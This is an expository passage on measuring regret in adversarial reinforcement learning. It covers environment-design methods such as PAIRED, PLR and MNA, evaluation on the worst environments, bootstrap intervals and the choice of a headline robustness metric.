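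## Regret when the adversary designs the environment

An adversary can also choose the environment instead of disturbing the policy's observations or actions, for example by placing the walls of a maze or shaping the ground that a robot walks on. Because the adversary chose every environment, there is no undisturbed run to compare against. Regret is therefore the gap between the policy's return and the best return that any policy could earn in the same environment. That best return is unknown during training, because finding it means solving each new environment.

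An adversary that only lowered the policy's return would build mazes with unreachable goals. In such a maze the best possible return is as low as the policy's, so regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to build it. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proved that any policy whose largest regret is as small as possible succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so. The proof assumes that every outcome is a success or a failure, and that returns within each group vary by less than the gap between the groups. The guarantee applies to true regret, which training methods have to estimate.

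### A second agent as the reference

The method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, PAIRED, trains the agent alongside a second agent, called the antagonist, and an adversary that sets the environment. Both agents play several episodes in each environment, and the adversary maximises

estimated regret = highest return of the antagonist − mean return of the agent

Dennis and colleagues found that using the highest return made the estimate less noisy. It also makes the estimate positive when the two agents are equally good. Suppose a success is worth 1, each agent succeeds half the time, and each plays four episodes. The antagonist fails all four with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06, so its highest return averages 0.94, and the estimate averages

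0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44

although neither agent is better. With success rate p and n episodes, the average is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

| Success rate of both agents | Estimate, 1 episode | Estimate, 4 episodes | Estimate, 10 episodes | True regret if the best policy always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

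The accuracy of the 0.44 estimate depends on whether the maze is random. If nothing in it is random, a single success proves that some sequence of moves reaches the goal. The best return is then 1, both agents have a true regret of 0.5, and the estimate is slightly too low. But if the only door opens in half of all episodes, no policy can succeed more often than that, so the true regret is zero and the estimate is too high by 0.44. An adversary trained on this estimate would be rewarded for building environments where chance decides the outcome.

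The estimate fails completely when neither agent can solve the maze. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent may have to fetch a key to get through a locked door. Such a maze gets a high estimate only if the antagonist can use the key, but the antagonist trains on the same mazes as the agent and is likely to fail too. The adversary therefore rarely builds mazes that require the key, and the trained agent did extremely poorly on test mazes that require it.

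The antagonist can also win just because the environment happens to favour it. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED often settled on simple tracks of this kind in a car-racing task.

### Estimates from the agent's own predictions

Other methods don't use an antagonist. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates environments at random, scores each one, and trains the agent repeatedly on those with the highest scores. Jiang and colleagues proposed two scores as estimates of regret. Both use V(s), the agent's learned prediction of the return it will earn from state s.

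Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far the agent exceeded its own predictions:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

T is the length of the episode, and δₖ is how much better step k went than predicted, with a negative value if it went worse. The inner sum adds these differences from step t onwards. A constant λ between 0 and 1 helps to reduce the weight of later steps, and a negative total counts as zero. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because the predictions are for the agent's current policy, not the best one.

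Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces part of the prediction with R_max, the highest return the agent has earned in that environment so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

R_max does not depend on the current policy, but it is too low until the agent has done well in the environment at least once. If luck affects the outcome, R_max is biased upward in the same way as the antagonist's highest return, and more episodes can only raise it.

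Both estimates also depend on how accurate the predictions are. At the first step of an episode in a solvable maze, with a success worth 1 and γ = λ = 1, an agent that succeeds with probability p and predicts p has an average PVL of p(1 − p), because a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and a failure counts as zero. Once the agent has solved the maze, MaxMC equals the true regret, 1 − p. But an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings might be unable to tell the mazes apart at the start and predict 0.5 for all of them, whatever p is in each.

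| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate predictions | PVL, always predicts 0.5 | MaxMC, accurate predictions | MaxMC, always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the uninformative prediction, PVL is highest in the mazes the agent always solves, where its regret is zero. MaxMC gives the same value to every maze the agent has ever solved. With either kind of prediction, neither estimate detects the large regret in a solvable maze the agent has never solved.

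### What the estimates followed across 2,500 environments

Most researchers assumed these estimates were faithful until Rutherford and colleagues tested them in 2024. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers to a goal using laser distance readings. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random environments, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They ran the agent again in each environment and compared the two estimates with the agent's success rate, p, and with the environment's learnability, which they define as p(1 − p). Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero when it always or never succeeds.

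MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, but it rose slightly with success rate. In a solvable environment where only success counts, regret is one minus the success rate, so a regret estimate should fall as success rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that environments the agent had already mastered scored as high as those it could still learn from. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well, which would produce the pattern in the "always predicts 0.5" columns.

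This analysis covers one agent in one task, but the environments that the methods chose for training fit the same explanation. The agent's success rate averaged about 85 per cent in the environments that PLR had stored for training, and 94 to 97 per cent in those stored by ACCEL, a method that also makes small changes to stored environments. The average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 in every case. The agents spent much of their training on tasks they could already do.

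Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents with a score of 1 − p on environments they knew to be solvable, where this score is close to true regret. These agents did about as well as those from their own method, which trains on the environments with the highest learnability, and both beat the agents trained on the usual estimates of regret. Regret itself was therefore a good training signal, but the usual estimates of it were poor. Without the restriction to solvable environments, the score did poorly because it prioritized impossible ones.

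### A held-out test on the worst environments

Researchers had usually tested such agents on a few hand-designed environments, which shows little about the worst case. Rutherford and colleagues instead sample 10,000 random environments known to be solvable and run the frozen agent for ten episodes in each. They select the share α of environments with the lowest success rates, run new episodes in them, and report the average success rate in those new episodes. This average over the worst share of environments is a conditional value at risk (CVaR).

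The solvability check removes the need to estimate the best return. If some policy can always succeed in each environment, the best success rate is 1, so the evaluated policy's average regret in its worst environments is one minus its reported success rate.

The new episodes remove the selection bias, which is large with only ten episodes per environment. If a policy had a 90 per cent chance of success in every environment, the worst 100 of the 10,000 would still average about 58 per cent success in the first episodes.

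The procedure can also miss some of the hard environments. If the true success rate were 50 per cent in 100 environments and 90 per cent in the rest, about a third of the 100 that looked worst would be ordinary environments that scored badly by chance. The success rate on new episodes would then be about 64 per cent instead of 50, so the measured regret would be too small.

In single-agent JaxNav, all training methods had similar average success across all environments. They differed in the worst environments, where training on learnability did best among the methods that do not need to know which environments are solvable. The test works best for tasks with a clear success or failure and a way to check solvability. For a robot that earns points for distance walked, the best possible score on each piece of terrain is unknown, so a low score may only mean that the terrain is hard.

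### Newer estimates from 2025 and 2026

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second term to PVL. They train a model to predict what the agent will observe next and use its average error over the episode:

estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

They divide the regret of a single action into an error in the estimated value of the state, the immediate reward lost, and the future reward lost. PVL captures only the first part. The future loss depends partly on how well a learned model matches the real environment. They prove that, with the right α, the new estimate has a tighter worst-case error bound than PVL alone.

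The proof gives little indication of how accurate the estimate is in practice. The bound includes a constant for the rest of the regret, and the new term does not reduce that constant. The right α depends on quantities that are hard to measure, so Cho and colleagues chose it by trying three values. The proof also assumes that the distance between the predicted and the actual state is at most a fixed multiple of the model's training loss. This assumption fails for the squared error they use in a walking task, because the square of a small error shrinks faster than the error itself. The new term can also be positive when regret is zero, since an agent may solve a maze every time even though its next view is hard to predict.

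On 12 test mazes, agents trained with TRACED succeeded 66 per cent of the time after 10,000 training updates, compared with 54 per cent for ACCEL. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60 per cent and a version of PLR reached 65 per cent. TRACED also favours mazes where training seems to help the agent with other mazes, so not all of the gain comes from its new regret estimate.

Cho and colleagues tested the two components by removing one at a time, but the results differ between two of their tables. Without the prediction error, success fell from 70 to 40 per cent in the first table and from 70 to 60 in the second. Without the preference for helpful mazes, it fell to 65 per cent in the first and 50 in the second. The settings appear to be the same, so the differences probably come from variation between training runs. The evidence that the prediction error matters more is therefore weak.

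Cho and colleagues also ran the worst-environment test from Rutherford and colleagues on a multi-robot version of JaxNav. With three random seeds and about a fifth of the original training length, TRACED beat PLR at every share of worst environments and roughly matched training on learnability.

Mead and colleagues start from a different objection. PVL counts only episodes that go better than predicted, but hard environments tend to produce episodes that go worse. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), compares the agent's best prospect during a stretch of n steps with its prospect at the end of the stretch:

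Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max over j from 0 to n of Pₜ(j) − Pₜ(n)

Pₜ(j) is the discounted reward collected from step t to step t + j, plus the discounted prediction γʲV(sₜ₊ⱼ) of later reward. MNA averages G over stretches of different lengths and over all steps of the episode. It is zero if the agent has never solved the environment.

For example, an agent predicts a return of 0.5 at the start and 0.8 when the goal comes into view, then takes a wrong turn and runs out of time. Over the whole episode G is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, whereas PVL is zero because the outcome was worse than predicted.

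The idea comes from a lower bound on regret. If nothing is random and the predictions are exact, the agent could have repeated its moves up to the point with the best predicted outcome and continued from there, so the best policy must do at least that well. With learned predictions the bound can fail. G is also biased upward because it cannot be negative, so any fluctuation in the predictions raises it, even in a maze that the agent always solves. Setting MNA to zero in environments that the agent has never solved stops overoptimistic predictions from favouring impossible environments. However, this also gives zero to solvable environments that the agent has never solved, where the true regret is largest.

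To compare the estimates, Mead and colleagues trained agents with each one, using eight training runs per method, and tested them on hand-designed levels. The table gives the average success rates. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places.

| Training method | Estimate | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | none | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
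| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

In the mazes with a key, PLR with either older estimate did worse than training on random mazes with no estimate, while PLR with MNA did far better. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit tasks like Sokoban, where most random puzzles are impossible and many of the solvable ones are hard.

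### Checking an estimate against true regret

Cho and colleagues and Mead and colleagues showed that agents trained on their new estimates often do better on test levels, but neither group compared its estimates with true regret. Learnability is a poor measure of regret because it is zero in a solvable environment that the agent never solves, yet training on it worked about as well as training on something close to true regret. An estimate can therefore be useful for choosing training environments even if it doesn't measure regret accurately.

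This check would take little compute in small mazes, because a search program can find the shortest route. Mead and colleagues give a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the goal. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the limit is 250, the best return is 0.93. An agent that averages 0.60 over many new episodes then has a true regret of 0.33. A researcher could compare the estimates with the true regret across thousands of mazes. Taking the shortest route requires knowing the whole maze, so even an excellent agent that has to explore would have some regret.

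In larger tasks, a researcher can train a separate policy for each environment and use its return as the reference. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called FARR that does this with PPO, and notes that it takes a lot of compute when training takes many steps. Testing a finished policy can take less compute, because the researcher could train reference policies only for the environments where the finished policy did worst. If a reference policy has not finished learning, the measured regret will be too low.

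Existing policies can also serve as references. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) searches a football simulation for situations where a trained policy, TiZero, does worse than a reference policy. Its method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It repeatedly alters stored situations and keeps the variants with higher regret. The expected regret against any reference policy is a lower bound on the regret against the best policy, so adding references can raise the largest bound but not lower it. Because MADRID selects situations for high regret over many noisy comparisons, a researcher would need new matches to measure how much TiZero loses in them.

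## Reporting and comparing the regret of two policies

Policies A and B have each faced only one adversary so far, but a full report needs several. Suppose a researcher trains ten adversaries against each policy, with the same settings and different seeds, and runs each one on 100 held-out episodes. The results over the 1,000 episodes per policy match the earlier figures. A loses all 480 points in 20 episodes and 10 points in each of the other 980, and B loses 30 points in every episode.

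The training columns in the table cover each adversary's last 100 training episodes, except in the row for largest mean regret, which gives the highest 100-episode average at any checkpoint of any adversary. For the held-out value in that row, the researcher picks the adversary that did the most damage on its 100 held-out episodes and runs it on 1,000 new ones. An asterisk marks a figure invented to complete the example.

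| | A, training | A, held-out | B, training | B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | – | 480 | – | 480 |
| Attacked return | 465.3* | 460.6 | 453* | 450 |
| Mean regret | 14.7* | 19.4 | 27* | 30 |
| CVaR of regret, worst 5% of episodes | 104* | 198 | 30* | 30 |
| Largest mean regret over adversaries | 85.2* | 52.3* | 28.4* | 30* |
| Share of episodes losing more than 240 points | 1%* | 2% | 0%* | 0% |

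Policy A has the lower mean regret, while policy B has the lower CVaR and the lower largest mean regret. In A's training column, exploration by the adversaries makes the mean regret too low, and picking the highest checkpoint makes the largest mean regret too high.

The researcher should fix the threshold in the last row before seeing any results. B looks safer at 240 points, half the nominal return, but at 20 points the shares would be 2 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. The threshold should be the loss that matters in the task, such as the one at which a drone crashes.

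### Intervals that count adversaries as well as episodes

Suppose that A's 20 losses came from only three of the ten adversaries, which caused 12, 5 and 3 of them. The 1,000 episodes are then not independent evidence, because episodes with the same adversary tend to have similar outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. They resample whole training runs, each already reduced to an average over 100 episodes. The same method can resample adversaries and then episodes. Each repetition draws ten adversaries with replacement from the original ten, then 100 episodes with replacement from each chosen adversary's own episodes, and recomputes the table from these 1,000 episodes. After thousands of repetitions, the interval for each entry is the range that remains when the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of its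 values are removed.

The table compares this with the shortcut of drawing 1,000 episodes from the whole pool.

| Policy A, held-out | Estimate | Episodes only | Adversaries, then episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 19.4 | 15.6 to 23.6 | 10 to about 33 |
| Attacked return | 460.6 | 456.4 to 464.4 | about 447 to 470 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 198 | 123 to 283 | 10 to about 460 |
| Share losing more than 240 | 2% | 1.2% to 2.9% | 0% to about 4.8% |

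The two-stage interval for A's mean regret includes B's 30, so we cannot tell from these data which policy has the lower mean, although A's appears clearly lower under the shortcut. The interval's lower limit is 10 because about 3 per cent of the repetitions leave out all three damaging adversaries. The CVaR is extremely uncertain, and running more episodes with the same ten adversaries would barely narrow its interval.

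When two policies' intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference. The researcher resamples A's and B's adversaries separately, because they come from separate training runs, and subtracts B's mean regret from A's. The resulting interval runs from −20 to about 3. If every adversary faced the same 100 starting states, the researcher should also resample the states once per repetition and use that sample for all adversaries, since a hard state can affect all of them. To make a claim about the method that produced A, the researcher would also need to resample trained policies in an outermost stage.

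The two-stage procedure does not work for the largest mean regret, because no resample can contain an adversary stronger than the ones the researcher trained. About 35 per cent of resamples would omit the strongest of the ten. The researcher can instead keep the chosen adversary fixed and resample only its 1,000 new episodes. If 90 of them end in a total loss, the interval is about 44 to 61. This interval shows how precisely the researcher measured this adversary, but a stronger adversary could cause a regret above 61.

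B's intervals have zero width because all its regrets are 30, but its regret is still uncertain. None of the ten adversaries broke B, which is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 26 per cent of all adversaries trained this way being able to break it. This bound comes from the calculation behind the rule of three, with ten adversaries in place of N episodes.

Ten training runs are also few for a bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues found that their bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs per game, but they pooled 26 games. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow even after pooling, and they warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

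### Probability of improvement and the interquartile mean

An interval for the difference in means shows how large an improvement might be. Probability of improvement measures how often one policy beats the other. If x₁, …, x_K are the regrets of one policy and y₁, …, y_M those of the other, then

probability of improvement = share of all K × M pairs in which xᵢ is lower than yⱼ

with ties counting as half. Two equally good policies score 50 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues apply the measure to the scores of training runs and average it over tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found only a 40 to 50 per cent chance that a method called UCB-DrAC beat an older one, PLR, although its developers had claimed an improvement.

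The probability that a random episode of A has lower regret than a random episode of B is 98 per cent. If we compare the adversaries' mean regrets instead, the probability is 80 per cent, because eight of A's ten adversaries caused a mean regret below 30. Neither figure depends on the size of the losses. If A's regret in its worst episodes were 31 points instead of 480, the probability over episodes would still be 98 per cent. The measure is therefore useful alongside a mean or a CVaR but can't replace them.

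The interquartile mean is 10 for A and 30 for B. It excludes all 20 of A's failures, because they are among the 250 highest regrets that it discards. Even if A failed in a quarter of all episodes, its interquartile mean would still be 10, although its ordinary mean regret would be 127.5.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the interquartile mean to reinforcement learning for a different purpose, which was to compare learning algorithms over many games, where one extraordinary score can dominate the mean. They trimmed the scores of whole runs, not single episodes. Extreme results are often the ones that matter in a test of robustness, and trimming adversaries would also hide most of A's weakness. Without the two highest and two lowest of the ten mean regrets, the average is about 12, because the trimming removes the two most damaging adversaries.

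### Regret at several budgets

All the figures for A and B so far apply to one budget. A curve of mean regret against budget shows whether the comparison holds under a stronger or weaker attack. In the table, 1 stands for the original budget, and an asterisk again marks invented figures.

| Budget | Mean regret of A | Mean regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5* | 15* |
| 1 | 19.4 | 30 |
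| 2 | 160* | 70* |
| 4 | 475* | 470* |

The curves cross at about 1.1 times the original budget if straight lines join the points. A researcher who tested only at the original budget would favour A, and one who tested only at twice that budget would favour B. A single area under the curve, like the one in the RoAd-RL benchmark, would not show this crossing. Stating the range of budgets over which each policy does better is more informative.

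The rows at 0 and 4 give almost no information about the policies, and the five-point gap at 4 is as uninformative as the gaps between the CartPole policies under an unlimited adversary. A useful set of budgets starts where the regrets are close to zero, ends where they approach the ceiling, and has most of its points in between.

Researchers can also use the curve to find the budget an adversary needs to exceed a given loss. If the operator can tolerate a loss of 100 points, the adversary needs about 1.6 times the original budget to exceed that against A and about 2.15 times against B. This comparison does not require the researcher to pick one budget in advance.

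The true regret curve never falls as the budget grows, but a measured one can dip because training at a larger budget may have produced a weaker adversary. At each budget, the researcher should therefore test every adversary whose perturbations are allowed, select the one that causes the largest regret, and report its regret measured again on new episodes. Training new adversaries at each budget multiplies the computation needed for the search.

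The curves of policies trained for one strength of attack often cross. Schott and colleagues (2026) tested policies for the simulated robot HalfCheetah at many strengths of a gradient-based attack on its observations. Each policy trained at a constant strength did well at that strength, but its robustness carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained on random strengths were robust over a wider range. Their own method, which adapts the strength to the situation, gave higher returns than random strengths at every strength tested. They used three training seeds and 20 episodes per checkpoint, and averaged over the last five checkpoints, so each curve describes a stage of training rather than a single policy that an operator could deploy.

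### What to disclose, with a published example

Readers can compare two regret figures only if they can tell how the researchers produced each one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, a 2025 paper, shows how much of this information a careful study gives. It introduces two training methods, VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT, which estimate an adversary's effect from the agent's own Q-values and so need no extra steps in the environment. It compares them with other methods on four simulated robots under about nine attacks, some learned and some computed directly.

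| Item | Effect on the regret | What the 2025 paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reference return | Can reverse the ranking of two policies | Nominal return of every policy |
| Budget | Sets how much damage is possible | ε for each robot, from 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Number of adversaries | A larger search tends to find larger losses | About 70 training runs for attackers that learn with PPO, and four for each kind that learns with SAC |
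| Search settings | A poor grid makes a policy look robust | Settings for the SAC attackers, but no list for the PPO ones |
| Adversaries' training steps | Too few steps understate the regret | Same settings as the agents for SAC, and earlier papers' code for PPO |
| Episodes and seeds | Set the width of the intervals | 20 episodes, and eight training seeds per method |
| Selection rule | Can bias the result in either direction | The median policy of the eight, and the lowest score over all attacks |

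A description of the budget also needs to include how ε is scaled. The paper's attacks scale it by the normaliser that each policy learned in training, which rescales observations by their mean and spread. Two policies that saw different ranges of speeds can therefore face different perturbations in physical units at the same ε.

The selection rule matters most for interpreting the scores. Choosing the median policy keeps a lucky training run from determining the result. But the paper's ± figures cover only that policy's 20 episodes, not the variation among the eight training runs. The lowest score is the minimum of many noisy averages, and the paper does not describe testing the attacker that produced it on new episodes.

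For the walking robot Walker2d, Robust-SAC, which penalises changes of action under small perturbations, has a worst score of 5,180 ± 808, and VALT-SOFT has 4,981 ± 1,567. With 20 episodes each, the difference of 199 points has a standard error of about 390, not counting variation between training runs. The nominal returns are 5,840 and 5,604, so the regrets are 660 and 623. Robust-SAC therefore has the better worst score and VALT-SOFT has the lower regret, but neither ranking is reliable.

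*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports more about its adversaries, including the full search space. Its software saves the reward of every episode and the seeds for each attack. If researchers publish these files, readers can compute an ordinary mean, a CVaR or a two-stage interval in place of an interquartile mean.

### The dispute over a headline number

Researchers often want one number to rank policies by, but they disagree about which to use. The ranking of A and B depends on that choice. A is better on mean regret and regret at half the budget, while B is better on the CVaR and the largest mean regret.

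The argument for worst-case return is that a real attacker needs only one adversary that works, so the 2025 paper puts the worst score across attacks in its final column. But a worst score over 70 adversaries measures something different from a worst score over 2,328. A single adversary that few attackers might find can also decide the ranking.

A tail average is less sensitive to one result. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* recommends choosing the share α to suit the application, with a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where worst-case return would be too cautious. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), use a related family of measures to choose small sets of tests for trained policies, including drivers for a racing game. A k-of-N measure samples N outcomes and averages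 the k worst. They apply it to errors in test scores, but it works for regret too. For policy A, the expected values are

20-of-20 = 19.4

1-of-20 = 166

5-of-100 = 196

The first is the ordinary mean. As N grows with k/N fixed at 5 per cent, the measure approaches the CVaR of 198. Morrill and colleagues say the choice of k and N reflects the designer's tolerance for bad outcomes, so it depends on the application and can't be settled statistically. The report must also state whether the tail consists of adversaries or episodes. The worst tenth of A's adversaries is one adversary with a mean regret of about 52, while the worst 5 per cent of A's episodes have a mean regret of 198.

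Those who favor average performance under milder attacks point out that policies spend most of their time under ordinary conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, note that strong attacks are relatively rare in real deployments. They also prove that the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack, provided that no permitted false observation changes which action is best. They argue that states where this condition fails are very rare in complex tasks. When the condition holds, a policy can be robust without losing any nominal return, so evaluators could require both.

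Trained policies often fall short of that ideal. On HalfCheetah in the 2025 paper, ordinary SAC earned 10,985 undisturbed and −51 at worst, and VALT-EPS earned 6,027 and 4,647. Under random noise within the same budget, SAC still led by 6,411 to 5,900. If a share q of episodes faced the worst attack and the others none, the two average returns would be equal when

10,985 − 11,036q = 6,027 − 1,380q, so q ≈ 0.51

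SAC earns more on average unless the strongest attack occurs in about half of all episodes. An operator who cares only about total reward has little reason to choose the other policy and lose almost 5,000 points in every undisturbed episode. But if a return of −51 means the robot broke, even one attack in a hundred episodes may be too many.

The strongest measured adversary is most relevant when someone can study the policy and choose how to attack it. An average over realistic disturbances suits sensor noise and other faults that don't adapt. The tail average is appropriate when failures are serious but the disturbance is not tailored to the policy.

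An operator can also keep two numbers separate, setting a floor on one and ranking policies by the other. Andam and colleagues train policies this way, maximising nominal return subject to a minimum worst-case return. Suppose the operator of A and B requires an average return of at least 440 against the strongest adversary found. B passes with 450, but A fails with 427.7. With a floor of 400, both pass, and the operator can choose by average return.
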